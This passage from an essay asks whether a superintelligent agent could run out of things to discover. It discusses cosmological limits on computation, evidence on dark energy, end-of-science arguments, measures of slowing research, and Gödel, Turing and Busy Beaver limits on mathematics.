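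Suppose an agent uses 400 bits of its memory as a counter and adds one at every step. It will use up all the energy it can ever collect before the counter gets back to zero, so the agent as a whole never returns to an earlier state. The number of possible states of a gigabyte of memory has 2.4 billion digits, and a superintelligence would presumably have much more memory than that.

An agent that computes irreversibly therefore runs out of energy long before it runs out of states, so the finite number of states would not force it to repeat its thoughts. Of the three ways of running out, this is the exhaustion of means.

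This doesn't show that the agent's thoughts would stay interesting. The counter is always in a new state but never learns anything. A large memory doesn't guarantee variety either, since a mind with a gigabyte could still alternate between two thoughts, although the size of its memory wouldn't force it to.

The same limit rules out many brute-force searches. An agent that had to erase one bit for each message it examined could not examine every possible 50-byte message.

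### What reversible computing changes

The energy limit applies to operations that erase information, and computers can in principle avoid erasing. A machine that adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7 loses the information about which numbers it added. If it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 4 by subtraction. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done without erasing information. The machine runs forward and records its intermediate steps, copies out the answer, and then runs backward, clearing the record by undoing each step.

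Gurses explains that such logic requires no minimum energy per step. Running the machine at a finite speed produces some heat, but slowing it down can make that heat arbitrarily small. The figure of $10^{120}$ then no longer limits how many steps the agent can take, and repetition becomes the limit.

That limit is very far away for anything with a reasonable memory. Quantum mechanics caps how many steps per second a given amount of energy can support. With $3.5\times10^{67}$ joules, the cap is about $2\times10^{101}$ steps per second. A reversible machine running at that speed would take about 400 billion years to go through all the states of a 400-bit memory. Every extra bit doubles the time, so 500 bits would take about $5\times10^{41}$ years. If the agent turned all the energy it collected into memory, at the maximum density that Krauss and Starkman allow, it would have about $2^{10^{120}}$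 states.

A curious agent would still be limited by its memory. When it runs a computation backward, it undoes everything it worked out except the answers it has copied, and each copy takes up blank memory. Once the memory is full, the agent can record a new discovery only by erasing an old one, which uses energy, or by undoing an old one, which means going back through the computation that produced it. So it could go on thinking for an enormously long time, but the amount it knew at any one time would stop growing.

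Krauss and Starkman are more pessimistic in their 1999 paper. They argue that anything worth calling life observes its surroundings and starts new calculations, and that both require it to reset its registers. They concede that "an existence, even nirvana, might be possible" without this, but they don't call it life. Their requirement seems too strict for an agent doing pure mathematics, which could do a great deal between resets. It is more convincing for an agent that wants to learn about nature, because that agent needs memory to store new observations.

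Errors are probably a bigger problem. Fluctuations will sometimes flip a bit, and correcting the mistake means erasing the information about what went wrong. At any steady error rate, however low, these corrections will eventually use up a finite store of energy. Reversible computing can raise the limit that energy sets on computation by a huge factor, but removing that limit would take a machine whose errors kept becoming rarer forever.

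### Thinking forever on a finite supply of energy

In 1979, before anyone knew that the universe's expansion was accelerating, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to think an unlimited number of thoughts with a limited amount of energy. His scheme, as Krauss and Starkman restate it, assumes that a creature copied into a colder form would have the same experiences, only more slowly. At half the temperature, it would think half as fast and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. A creature that kept cooling could therefore get more and more thoughts out of each joule.

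The difficulty is waste heat. A creature at temperature $T$ produces heat in proportion to $T^2$ but can radiate it away only in proportion to $T^3$, so below a certain temperature it can no longer keep cool. Dyson's solution was for the creature to alternate between thinking and hibernating until it has radiated away the heat, with the hibernations getting longer as the universe cools.

Suppose the temperature falls over time as $t^{-p}$ and the creature is awake for a fraction of the time that shrinks at the same rate. Its total thinking time and its total energy use are then

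$$\int t^{-2p}\,dt\quad\text{and}\quad\int t^{-3p}\,dt.$$

The total number of thoughts is infinite if $p$ is at most 1/2, and the total energy used is finite if $p$ is greater than 1/3, so any value in between allows infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy. With $p=0.4$, starting from time 1, the creature has used half of its energy by time 32. By time $10^{10}$ it has used 99% and has had 99 times as many thoughts as it had by time 32. Its energy never runs out, and each time the remainder falls to a tenth after that, the total number of thoughts it has had grows about tenfold.

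This plan fails in a universe with a cosmological constant. The creature can't cool below the temperature of the cosmological horizon, so the energy needed for each thought stops falling, and a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

Krauss and Starkman argued in 1999 that the plan would fail in any other expanding universe too. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and could break while nobody is awake to repair it. The creature would also lose thermal contact with its surroundings, because it will only ever meet a finite number of background photons, and it could then no longer shed heat in the way Dyson assumed. Their most general objection is that every irreversible computation leaves a system in a lower energy quantum state, and a finite system has only a limited number of lower states to move into.

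Freese and Kinney replied to the last objection in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), arguing that the horizon sets the lowest available energy because no wave can be longer than the horizon is wide. If the horizon keeps growing, lower-energy states keep becoming available. They call this argument speculative and admit that a system with an endless supply of new states may not count as finite. The argument also doesn't solve the alarm clock problem. That problem looks less fundamental, because a civilization could keep several clocks and check them each time it woke. But however a fixed number of parts is arranged, all of them could fail during a long enough sleep.

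### When dark energy is not constant

Freese and Kinney's main result concerns dark energy that weakens. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If $w$ is −1, the density never changes. Each time distances in the universe double, the density drops by about 19% if $w$ is −0.9 and rises by about 23% if $w$ is −1.1.

For any constant $w$ above −1, even one low enough to keep the expansion accelerating, the horizon grows in proportion to time and its temperature falls as $1/t$. This is faster than Dyson's creature needs to cool, so his scheme works again. Freese and Kinney also looked at quintessence, a hypothetical field whose energy changes as it rolls down a slope. They found that the scheme works on some slopes but fails if the slope is too gentle, because the horizon then cools forever but too slowly to keep the total energy use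 finite.

Freese and Kinney write that unlimited computation is possible for every constant $w$ except −1, but they considered only values from −1 upward. Dark energy weakens over time when $w$ is above −1. Their result is consistent with Krauss and Starkman's 2004 paper, which considers values below −1, where dark energy strengthens and can make the limit on computation much stricter. As it strengthens, the horizon closes in and gets hotter, so each thought takes more energy as time passes. An agent in that universe should do its thinking early and close to its fuel. For $w=-1.2$, Krauss and Starkman estimate that spreading the work over many sites could be up to $10^{10}$ times as efficient as doing it at home.

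Even if dark energy weakened, the agent's memory would still be limited, because new building material keeps disappearing over the horizon as long as the expansion accelerates. Freese and Kinney conclude that "while life itself may be immortal, any individual is doomed to mortality." With a fixed memory, the agent could avoid running out of energy and keep thinking forever, but by the repetition argument it would eventually run out of new thoughts.

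### Is dark energy changing?

The best evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which has been mapping galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a particular distance apart, now about 490 million light-years. Astronomers can reconstruct how fast the universe was expanding by measuring how large this distance appears at different times in the past.

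In March 2025, the DESI team published results from three years of data covering more than 14 million galaxies and quasars (very bright galactic centres). UC Santa Cruz (2025) reported that the data alone were consistent with a cosmological constant, meaning dark energy that does not change over time. When the team added measurements of the early universe's afterglow, supernovae and the bending of light by matter, the combinations favoured changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, according to Fermilab. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a deviation of at least 3 sigma about 0.3% of the time. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they announce a discovery, and many 3-sigma results have disappeared as more data came in.

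The evidence has since become somewhat weaker. A recalibration of one of the supernova collections reduced the significance to 3.2 sigma. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tried five formulas for how dark energy might change with three sets of supernovae, and found between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma. In July 2026, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) added a new measurement based on hydrogen gas between distant quasars and Earth. According to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), the DESI result released that month moved part of the evidence back toward a cosmological constant.

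Other results are mixed on whether dark energy is changing. Lea (2026) reported in September, in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, that a new catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae favours change. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026), which uses the way matter distorts images of galaxies, also favours change. But that analysis includes DESI's distances and an existing set of supernovae, so it is not a fully independent check. The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile, got results that "align most closely" with a cosmological constant, according to Astronomy's *Dark Energy Survey releases Year 6 results*. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes the survey's final results as not quite fitting the standard theory.

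Experts disagree about DESI's result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by it. The cosmologist George Efstathiou told Schilling he is more than 99.998% sure that the team's interpretation is wrong. The evidence is probably best described as a hint of about 3 sigma that has survived a year and a half of new data without getting stronger. DESI finished its planned five-year map in April 2026, and the full data will show whether the hint grows or disappears, according to IFAE's *DESI completes planned 3D map of the universe and continues exploring* (2026).

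If the hint is right, dark energy was getting stronger in the past, when $w$ was below −1, and is weakening now that $w$ is above −1. *Coupled dark energy and apparent phantom crossing* (2026) puts the switch at a redshift of about 0.37 to 0.45, between four and five billion years ago. Many theorists distrust values below −1, and the paper describes a way to avoid them. If dark matter has been losing mass to dark energy, astronomers who assume that its mass is constant would infer a switch that never happened. The minimum loss required is 4.6% to 6.9% of dark matter's mass, depending on the supernovae used.

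### What this would mean for the budget

The agent's budget depends on what dark energy does over trillions of years, and the measurements cover only the past. The usual formula for fitting them is

$$w=w_0+w_a(1-a),$$

where $a$ is the size of the universe relative to today. The data favour a negative $w_a$. If we carried the formula into the future, $w$ would then rise without limit, and dark energy would soon vanish. But astronomers chose the formula because it is simple and fits the data, and it was never meant as a forecast.

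Dark energy could weaken for a while and then settle at a lower constant value. The universe would still have a horizon and a minimum temperature, so the number of possible erasures would be finite, though larger than $10^{120}$. In the simple calculation, this number is inversely proportional to the square of the expansion rate, so a final rate ten times slower would allow about a hundred times as many erasures.

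If dark energy instead kept weakening quickly enough, Dyson's scheme would face no minimum temperature. If it weakened so much that the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, the permanent horizon would disappear too, and the agent could in principle reach more and more galaxies. Krauss and Starkman (1999) argue that even then the agent could collect only a finite amount of energy, because matter thins out as the universe grows and no machine can extend its reach fast enough to compensate. They reach the same conclusion about information, so the agent's memory would also remain finite.

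Schilling mentions that if dark energy faded away completely, gravity might stop the expansion and pull everything back together in a Big Crunch. This would be worse for the agent because time would be short. According to Ćirković's bibliography, some collapsing universes last only about $10^{11}$ years, less than a tenth of the time Krauss and Starkman's agent would spend waiting for the sky to cool.

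Some physicists hope for a way around all of these limits, and David Deutsch has argued that infinite computation may be possible. Krauss and Starkman mention wormholes and artificial baby universes, through which an agent might escape or at least send out information, but they call these ideas "vastly more speculative" than the rest of their analysis. Vaas adds that even an agent that created a new universe might be unable to send a message into it. The new universe's rapid early expansion would stretch the message so much that the inhabitants would live inside a tiny corner of a single letter.

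## Whether the laws of nature could all be found

Even an agent with energy to spare might run out of laws to discover. The argument that it would has three premises: the basic laws of nature are finite in number, an inquirer can discover each of them only once, and an inquirer with enough ability and time will eventually discover them all. If all three are true, a superintelligence will one day find the last basic law and have no more of them to discover.

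The best-known illustration of the second premise comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared finding the laws to discovering America, which can happen only once, in lectures at Cornell in 1964. He thought the search could end with physicists learning all the laws, or with experiments getting harder and more expensive while the remaining puzzles got duller. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent extended the argument beyond physics in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). According to Salon (1996), a book by Stent left the science journalist John Horgan afraid that the great era of discovery was over. In *The End of Science* (1996), Horgan himself argued, according to Reason's reviewer, that discovery is over in much the way that exploration of the Earth is.

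The cosmologist John Barrow set out the possibilities more neutrally in his book *Impossibility*. The forum thread *Sabine Hossenfelder Worries That Science Might Be Coming To An End* (2023) quotes a video in which the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder summarizes his argument. Knowledge of the laws is either finite or infinite, and so is an inquirer's capacity to acquire it. The search goes on forever only if both are infinite. If only the knowledge is finite, the inquirer learns all of it, which is exhaustion of supply. If only the capacity is finite, the inquirer stops with laws still unknown, which is exhaustion of means. If both are finite, the outcome depends on which runs out first. An agent in a universe with constant dark energy has a finite capacity whatever the laws are like, so its search must end in one of these two ways.

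### Horgan's two claims

In *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, Horgan (1997) argues that the greatest obstacle to pure science is its past success. Scientists have mapped physical reality from quarks to galaxies and worked out the main story from the big bang to *Homo sapiens*. He thinks both accounts are essentially true and will still hold in a thousand years. He says most scientists now fill in details, while the more ambitious ones turn to speculation that no experiment can check, which he calls ironic science.

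Horgan (2026) restated the thesis in February, in *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, and found his old book "wasn't gloomy enough". He argues that scientists will never top their greatest hits, which he lists as the big bang, relativity, quantum theory, evolution, genetics and the second law of thermodynamics. He also argues that they will never solve the big mysteries, such as how the universe came to be, how life began, and how matter makes a conscious mind.

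Horgan's first claim is that the supply of great discoveries has run out, and his second is that humans lack the means to solve the mysteries that remain. These claims are in tension. If the explanation of the universe's origin were a law as deep as relativity, a great discovery would remain, though humans could not make it. Horgan can keep the first claim as a forecast about human scientists, but to apply it to a superintelligence he would need to show either that the unsolved mysteries involve no great laws or that no inquirer could discover those laws.

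Several of Horgan's obstacles seem much smaller for a superintelligence. His main example of ironic science is string theory, which describes everything as tiny vibrating strings. He writes that testing it directly would take a particle accelerator 1,000 light-years around. No human government will fund one, but the ring would be only about 320 light-years across, in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across, and Krauss and Starkman's imagined agent collects matter from billions of light-years away. The machine might not work, but its size alone doesn't rule it out. Horgan also points out that a spaceship travelling at a million miles an hour would need 3,000 years to reach the nearest star, which is a short time for an agent that has a billion years.

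Horgan considers the question of how likely life was to arise unanswerable, because statistics require more than one data point and we have only one history of life. An agent that surveyed a billion planets, or ran a billion experiments on lifeless chemistry, would have more data points. But it couldn't use the same method to find out how likely our universe was, because it would still have only one universe to examine. Its position would even get worse with time, because the expansion of space destroys evidence about the early universe.

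In a passage that the forum thread reproduces, Horgan recalls predicting in *The End of Science* that a godlike computer in the far future would try to explain its own existence and fail, because the riddle has no answer. If he is right, the riddle offers nothing to discover, but an agent that could not tell whether an answer existed might go on wanting one. Horgan also says that science "can never quench our curiosity" and that we will stay in a permanent state of wonder. Even if his thesis is true, it implies an end to great discoveries but not to curiosity.

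His doubts about AI are weaker because they concern present systems and the institutions that use them. He thinks AI is unlikely to produce genuine breakthroughs, and he expects it to flood journals with poor papers and encourage people to stop thinking. In September, Hall (2026) wrote in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI had already solved some open problems in mathematics, though biologists and chemists had benefited much less.

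### Whether the list of laws is finite

People have announced the end of physics before. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had probably established most of the underlying principles and that future discoveries would come from measuring to the sixth decimal place. X-rays, radioactivity, the electron, the quantum and special relativity all followed within eleven years. In 1980 Stephen Hawking suggested that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century. The century ended without one, and he later gave up hope of finding one, partly because of an argument based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

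When Horgan presents his thesis, nine times out of ten he hears some version of "that's what they thought 100 years ago." He replies that physicists in the 1890s did not think they were finished, since they were still arguing about whether atoms exist. Michelson's speech shows that at least one eminent physicist came close to thinking so, but Horgan is right that there was no consensus. He also replies, more convincingly, that the objection extrapolates from a few centuries of unusually fast progress, which may have been a fluke.

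Failed forecasts can't show that the laws are endless. Suppose there are exactly fifty. Anyone who announces the end before the fiftieth is found will still be wrong, so we would see a run of premature announcements whether or not the list had an end. The failures do show that physicists' confidence is poor evidence that the list is complete. Horgan's own confidence has wavered. After studying quantum mechanics for a later book, he wrote that physics seemed "wobbly, ripe for revolution". Hossenfelder, who thinks Horgan has a point, notes that physicists still don't know what dark matter is or how to combine gravity with quantum theory. She offers these gaps as evidence that physics has stalled, but they are also evidence that it isn't finished.

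A more direct argument for the premise applies to an agent in a finite accessible universe. Suppose we count something as a law only if it shortens the agent's record of its observations by at least one bit. A record of $n$ bits can then support at most $n$ laws, because it can't be shortened by more than $n$ bits. If dark energy is constant, the entropy limit that Gurses uses restricts all the records such an agent could ever make to a total of fewer than $10^{123}$ bits. So the agent could have evidence for only finitely many laws, though there may be others that leave no trace it could use.

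This makes the first premise true but does little to support Horgan's argument, since the agent would run out of time before it finished a list of $10^{123}$ laws. The evidence for a short list is that physicists have so far explained a vast range of phenomena with a few kinds of particle and a few forces, and each unification has made the list shorter. No one has shown whether this pattern will continue until there is a single theory, or whether physicists will keep finding new layers at higher energies.

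An agent that found the last law would have trouble knowing that it had. Explorers could tell when they had finished mapping the Earth's coastlines, because the planet has a closed surface and their map eventually had no blank parts. There is no known way to tell that a list of the laws of nature is complete, and the agent could not in general prove that no shorter description of its data exists. It could keep testing its laws in new conditions, and each test they passed would make it slightly more confident and leave it less to learn from the next one.

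### Rescher on questions and returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher rejected the idea of a final theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he held that inquiry never ends because every answer raises at least one new question that presupposes it. For example, nobody could ask which chromosome carries the gene for cystic fibrosis before learning that chromosomes carry genes.

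Horgan accepts this but denies that it helps. He argues that the new questions we can answer tend to be about details, such as whether our ancestors began walking upright three million years ago or four, while the deep ones, such as what came before the big bang, are beyond us. Rescher's principle is compatible with this reply, because it guarantees that some question will remain but not that there will be more laws to find. An agent that had dated the first upright walk to the nearest century could ask for the decade and then the year without discovering a new law. It could also ask why the final law holds and find that there is no reason.

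Rescher also thought that every scientific theory eventually gives way to a better one. He was extrapolating from the history of human theories, so his view is open to Horgan's complaint about extrapolating from past progress. Theories could keep replacing one another for a long time and eventually stop.

Rescher combined endless questions with diminishing returns. His law says that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of the available information:

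$$K=\log I.$$

If knowledge is measured as the base-10 logarithm of the number of items of information, a science with a million items has 6 units of knowledge. Reaching 7 units requires ten million items, which is nine million more, whereas the first unit required only ten. If information grows exponentially, knowledge grows at a steady rate.

Under this law, a superintelligence that multiplies its information by ten every century gains one unit of knowledge per century. Starting from $10^{20}$ bits, it would need $10^{120}$ bits after 100 centuries, which is about as many as Krauss and Starkman's agent could ever erase. If every new bit requires an erasure, it can't gain another unit after that. If it instead gathers information at a constant rate, it can continue for much longer, but each new unit arrives when the agent is ten times as old as it was at the previous one.

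The idea behind the law is reasonable. Rescher (2006), in *Epistemetrics*, distinguishes information from knowledge and observes that anyone who knows a general truth can infer countless particular ones, which makes counting facts pointless. Most new facts are further instances of something already known. With the bent coin, for example, each tenfold increase in flips adds about 1.7 bits, however many flips came before. The evidence from real science is thinner. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* tested the law against publication data for nineteenth-century mathematics and physics and found that it held except in each discipline's early phase. Data from two disciplines over one century can't show how the curve behaves after a billion years.

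Under Rescher's law, knowledge grows logarithmically, and a logarithm never stops rising. If the law holds without limit, the agent always has more to learn, though each advance takes more effort than the last. But if there is a finite number of laws of nature, knowledge of them must eventually stop growing. The two growth curves could look almost identical over a few centuries.

### Evidence that discovery is slowing

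Horgan now cites studies suggesting that science has become less productive. The best-known economic evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which measures research productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the number of researchers. The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by a factor of a little less than two, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

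Bloom and colleagues use figures for the whole economy to test whether new fields, such as electric power after steam, have made up for old ones that dried up. If they had, a constant number of researchers could have kept the economy growing at a constant rate, and that hasn't happened.

Their measure, however, treats an idea as a proportional improvement rather than counting discoveries, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Researchers could be making as many discoveries per head as ever, and the measure would still fall if each one added a smaller percentage to a larger economy.

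Citations provide another kind of evidence. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* that scored papers and patents on how disruptive they were. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* explains the score, called the CD index. A paper scores highly if later papers cite it but not the works it cites, as though it had made those works irrelevant. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the average had fallen steeply over the decades.

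Vincent Holst and colleagues objected in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that much of the measured decline came from bad records. A paper with no recorded references scores 1, the maximum, if anyone cites it, and such errors have become rarer over time. They checked a random sample of papers and patents with this score and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did contain references. *Nature* published a version of the criticism in August 2026 under the more cautious title "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", according to VUB (2026), the critics' university.

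Park, Leahey and Funk replied the same day. According to INSEAD, where Park works, they reran the analysis with the critics' data and statistical model and still found a decline, as large as the difference between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also found that a fifth of the works in the critics' data were not research, and an earlier version of their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), mentions the *Captain Underpants* children's books.

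The decline in disruptiveness is probably real, but its size and meaning are uncertain. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that correcting for missing patent citations reveals rising disruption in several areas of information technology. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) rejects the index altogether. But *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies and finds that most report a decline, including some that use no citations. One analysis of the text of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the 2026 list, and most of its studies were found by looking for work that cited four papers on the subject, including one of their own.

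A study on their list covers 41 million papers and finds that the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. Over the same period, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same while the number of ordinary papers grew quickly. If great discoveries were running out, we would expect the number of highly disruptive papers to fall. The steady number fits better with a world in which breakthroughs remain to be found and most of the extra effort goes elsewhere.

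The proposed causes of the decline also mostly concern people. Wu and colleagues list larger teams, ageing researchers, the growing dominance of elite scientists, peer reviewers who suppress unorthodox work, and the burden of knowledge, meaning the increasingly long training needed to reach the frontier. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that inventors are getting their first patent at older ages. Every human scientist has to start learning from nothing, but a superintelligence that could copy its knowledge into a new instance would need that training only once. The figures therefore reflect difficulties in doing research that the agent might not share, and we can't infer from them how many laws are left.

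### More hypotheses than experiments

If scientists lack ability rather than things to discover, more ability should help them discover more. AI has begun to provide a test of this. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said AI had enlarged their backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 25% said their backlog had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall cautions that the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

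A growing backlog suggests that these scientists don't lack ideas to test. It is weak evidence about the laws of nature, because most hypotheses in a working laboratory concern particular proteins or materials, and some will be false. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that the survey didn't examine the hypotheses' quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. Nearly half of the respondents said AI encourages safer projects in their own work.

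The shift toward experiments would affect a superintelligence too. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that even when reasoning is abundant, each simulation still uses time, energy and computing power. Gamble explains that in physical fields, checking a prediction means doing the experiment. An agent that thought a million times faster than a human would still have to wait for a mouse to grow old, or for light to cross its accelerator. With billions of years available, though, waiting would only delay its research.

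### What the laws leave unsettled

An agent that knew every basic law would still not know most of what is true. Horgan mentions the usual comparison with chess, whose simple rules allow a practically unlimited number of games. He sees some validity in it, but expects applied science to reach its limits too, and says that fusion power and a cure for ageing, for example, may prove too hard. Those are again limits on what people have managed so far.

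Chess has roughly $5\times10^{44}$ legal positions. An agent with $10^{120}$ operations could work out the best move in every one using a tiny fraction of them. Go has simpler rules, but about $2\times10^{170}$ legal positions on a full-sized board. An agent that had to examine them one by one would run out of energy after covering almost none of them. A proof might make the search unnecessary, but such a proof might not exist. In physics, too, knowing the rules is not enough to know their consequences. Physicists had the laws of quantum mechanics for about sixty years before anyone found a high-temperature superconductor, and they still disagree about why such materials work.

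Horgan defines a fundamental theory as one that applies broadly in space and time. He concedes that this makes every biological theory less fundamental than the cornerstones of physics, because biologists have studied life on only one planet. Yet his list of the greatest discoveries includes evolution and genetics. If discoveries of that scope count, an agent might find others on planets where life works differently, long after it had finished with physics.

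Particular facts don't follow from the laws alone. The law of gravity allows a star to have eight planets or five, and only observation reveals how many it has. Living things depend even more on accident. Horgan cites the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that if life on Earth started over a million times, mammals might never appear again. If so, no agent could predict the history of an inhabited planet from physics, and it would have to study each one separately.

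How long these facts would last depends on how closely the agent looks. If it could reach $10^{21}$ planets, which is a guess, glancing at one per second would take about 30 trillion years. A superintelligence would run out of planets sooner because it would survey many at once. With a trillion probes, it could finish the same survey in about 30 years, plus billions of years of travel.

A closer look would take far more. An Earth-sized planet has about $10^{50}$ atoms, so one bit about every atom on every planet comes to $10^{71}$ bits. If the agent stored one bit per atom, its record would need as many atoms as the planets contain. It could overwrite that record with each new survey. At today's temperature it has the energy for about $10^{90}$ erasures, enough to repeat the survey once a second for some 300 billion years, and the atoms would still be moving when the energy ran out. But most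 of what it recorded would be random motion, which only an agent like Alexander's atom cataloguer would want to know about.

Life would supply fewer facts, but probably better ones. If one planet in a billion were inhabited, the agent would have a trillion living worlds to study, but nobody knows the real fraction, and Earth may be the only one. Much of the history of life on these worlds would be lost for good, since most organisms die without leaving a fossil. New species would keep evolving as long as stars kept them warm, and the dimmest stars burn for trillions of years. After that, the agent would have to make nearly all new organisms itself.

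## Whether mathematics could be used up

An agent that had learned every law of nature and surveyed every planet could still do mathematics. The infinite number of mathematical statements doesn't by itself guarantee endless discovery. There are infinitely many sums of two whole numbers, yet a child who has learned to add has little left to discover about them, because one method gives every answer. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single method answers every mathematical question, so a curious agent could not finish mathematics by learning one.

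### Why no method answers everything

Some parts of mathematics have a method that settles every question. Mojżesz Presburger found one in 1929 for statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, and Alfred Tarski later found one for the geometry taught in schools.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to any system of axioms that contains basic arithmetic, including multiplication, that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), and whose proofs a computer could check. For any such system, there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel published the theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser gave it this general form in 1936. *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) describes the result as ruling out a mathematical "theory of everything".

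An agent could adopt the undecided statement as a new axiom. But the enlarged system meets the same conditions, so it has an undecided statement of its own. Adding infinitely many axioms at once doesn't help either, provided a computer can recognize which statements are axioms.

Some programs eventually halt and others run forever. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can correctly determine which is which in every case. If a program H could do this, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, which reads the code of any program and runs H to check whether that program would halt if it were given its own code. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. So when D is given its own code, it runs forever if H's output is that it will halt, and halts if H's output is that it won't. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

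Turing showed that no general test can determine whether a program halts. A form of incompleteness follows. Any system that proves only true statements, and whose proofs a computer can go through one by one, must leave unsettled whether some programs halt. If it settled every case, a computer could search its proofs until it reached the one about a given program, and that search would be a general test for halting.

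A superintelligence would presumably adopt new axioms over time, perhaps choosing them by experiment, by taste or by arguing with copies of itself. But if a computer could simulate the whole agent, a computer could also list everything the agent would ever assert about which programs halt. The same argument then applies, and the agent must either be wrong about some programs or leave some unsettled. An agent could avoid this limit only by consulting a physical process that no computer can simulate, and nobody has found one that answers such questions.

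### The Busy Beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó gave a concrete example of this endless supply by defining a list of numbers about Turing machines. These are very simple computers that move along an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. A machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, its state and the symbol on its current square determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and whether it goes to another state or halts.

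Some Turing machines with $n$ states eventually halt when started on a tape full of zeros, and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number BB($n$) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

One machine with two states writes a 1 at every step. In state A, it moves right if it read a 0 and left if it read a 1, then switches to state B. In state B, if it read a 0, it moves left and switches back to A, and if it read a 1, it halts. It halts on its sixth step and leaves four 1s on the tape. No two-state machine that halts runs for longer, so BB(2) is 6.

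The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for that many steps before halting, but proving that no other halts later took another 35 years. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, the bbchallenge Collaboration (2025) decided whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. A computer checked the whole proof, which established the first new Busy Beaver value in over 40 years.

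No program can compute BB($n$) for every $n$, because such a program would give a general test for halting. The test would run an $n$-state machine for BB($n$) steps, and a machine still running after that will never halt. BB($n$) also eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute.

The growth is already extreme at six states. Mathematicians write $10\uparrow\uparrow 3$ for a tower of three tens, $10^{10^{10}}$. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a contributor known as mxdys proved in June 2025 that

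$$\text{BB}(6) > 10\uparrow\uparrow(10\uparrow\uparrow(10\uparrow\uparrow 8)).$$

Three power towers of tens give a sense of this number's size. The first has eight tens, the second has as many tens as the value of the first, and the third has as many tens as the value of the second. Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that mxdys had set a record nine days earlier.

Nobody knows the exact value of BB(6). As of 30 October 2026, 1,303 six-state machines remained unsettled, or 608 if equivalent ones count once. The number is falling, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of September's progress to AI solvers.

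Nobody has proved whether a machine called Antihydra ever halts. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers keep turning up about equally often, that will almost certainly never happen. BusyBeaverWiki calls the machine "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously".

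### Where standard set theory stops

Someone may eventually prove whether Antihydra halts. For some larger machines, the usual axioms are not enough to settle the question. These axioms, called ZFC, are the standard version of set theory, and nearly all ordinary mathematics follows from them. A programmer can build a Turing machine that goes through every possible ZFC proof and halts if it finds a proof that 0 equals 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever. But Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so ZFC can't prove that the machine runs forever.

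ZFC also cannot prove the value of the Busy Beaver number BB($n$), where $n$ is the number of states in such a machine. If it could, it could also prove that the machine never halts, by showing that it is still running after BB($n$) steps.

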